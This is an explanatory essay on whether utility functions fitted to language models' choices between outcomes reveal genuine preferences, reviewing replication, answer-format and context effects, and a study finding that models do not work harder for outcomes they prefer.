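When Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of their questions, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

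These findings are compatible because averaging over both orders can give stable utilities even if single answers depend on the order. But someone who uses a model gets a single answer, which the average may not predict.

The answer format can also create a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This kind of ranking of countries did not replicate when Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent. In a forced choice, even a very slight leaning counts as a preference, and fitting a curve to such preferences can then produce an alarming exchange rate.

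Context affects choices too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the wording suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. This needn't be inconsistent, because a treat is a reason to buy something nicer. The smaller effect of paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account is harder to justify, though people show similar effects.

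### What a good fit leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Across four subjects, including animal species and government policies, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9 percent. So the original finding replicates well when tested in the same format.

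They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

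Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to improve, since entries won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the model to do well. They also didn't ignore what the prize would fund, since entries written when it would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated cause.

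This is strong evidence that the measured preferences don't act as incentives for this kind of work. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since a conscientious translator may care which charity receives the prize money and still translate equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman draw the narrower conclusion that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence of motivation elsewhere.

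Games provide a more direct test, because the player's choices affect the outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to questions and uses those estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when a player has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

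A utility function that fits a model's choices summarises them and predicts further answers to similar questions, but it doesn't explain why the model gives those answers. A utility function would perfectly fit even the choices of a program that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet. Language models plainly respond to what the outcomes mean, but they may be predicting what a sensible person would choose. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The models therefore contain this information, but a model that only tracked how good people consider each outcome might contain it too.

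Functionalists therefore have good reason to ascribe preferences to a model when it chooses between two described outcomes, but much weaker reason to say that the same preferences guide it when it writes an essay or plays a game. Philosophers who think preferences are states of mind would need a different kind of evidence.
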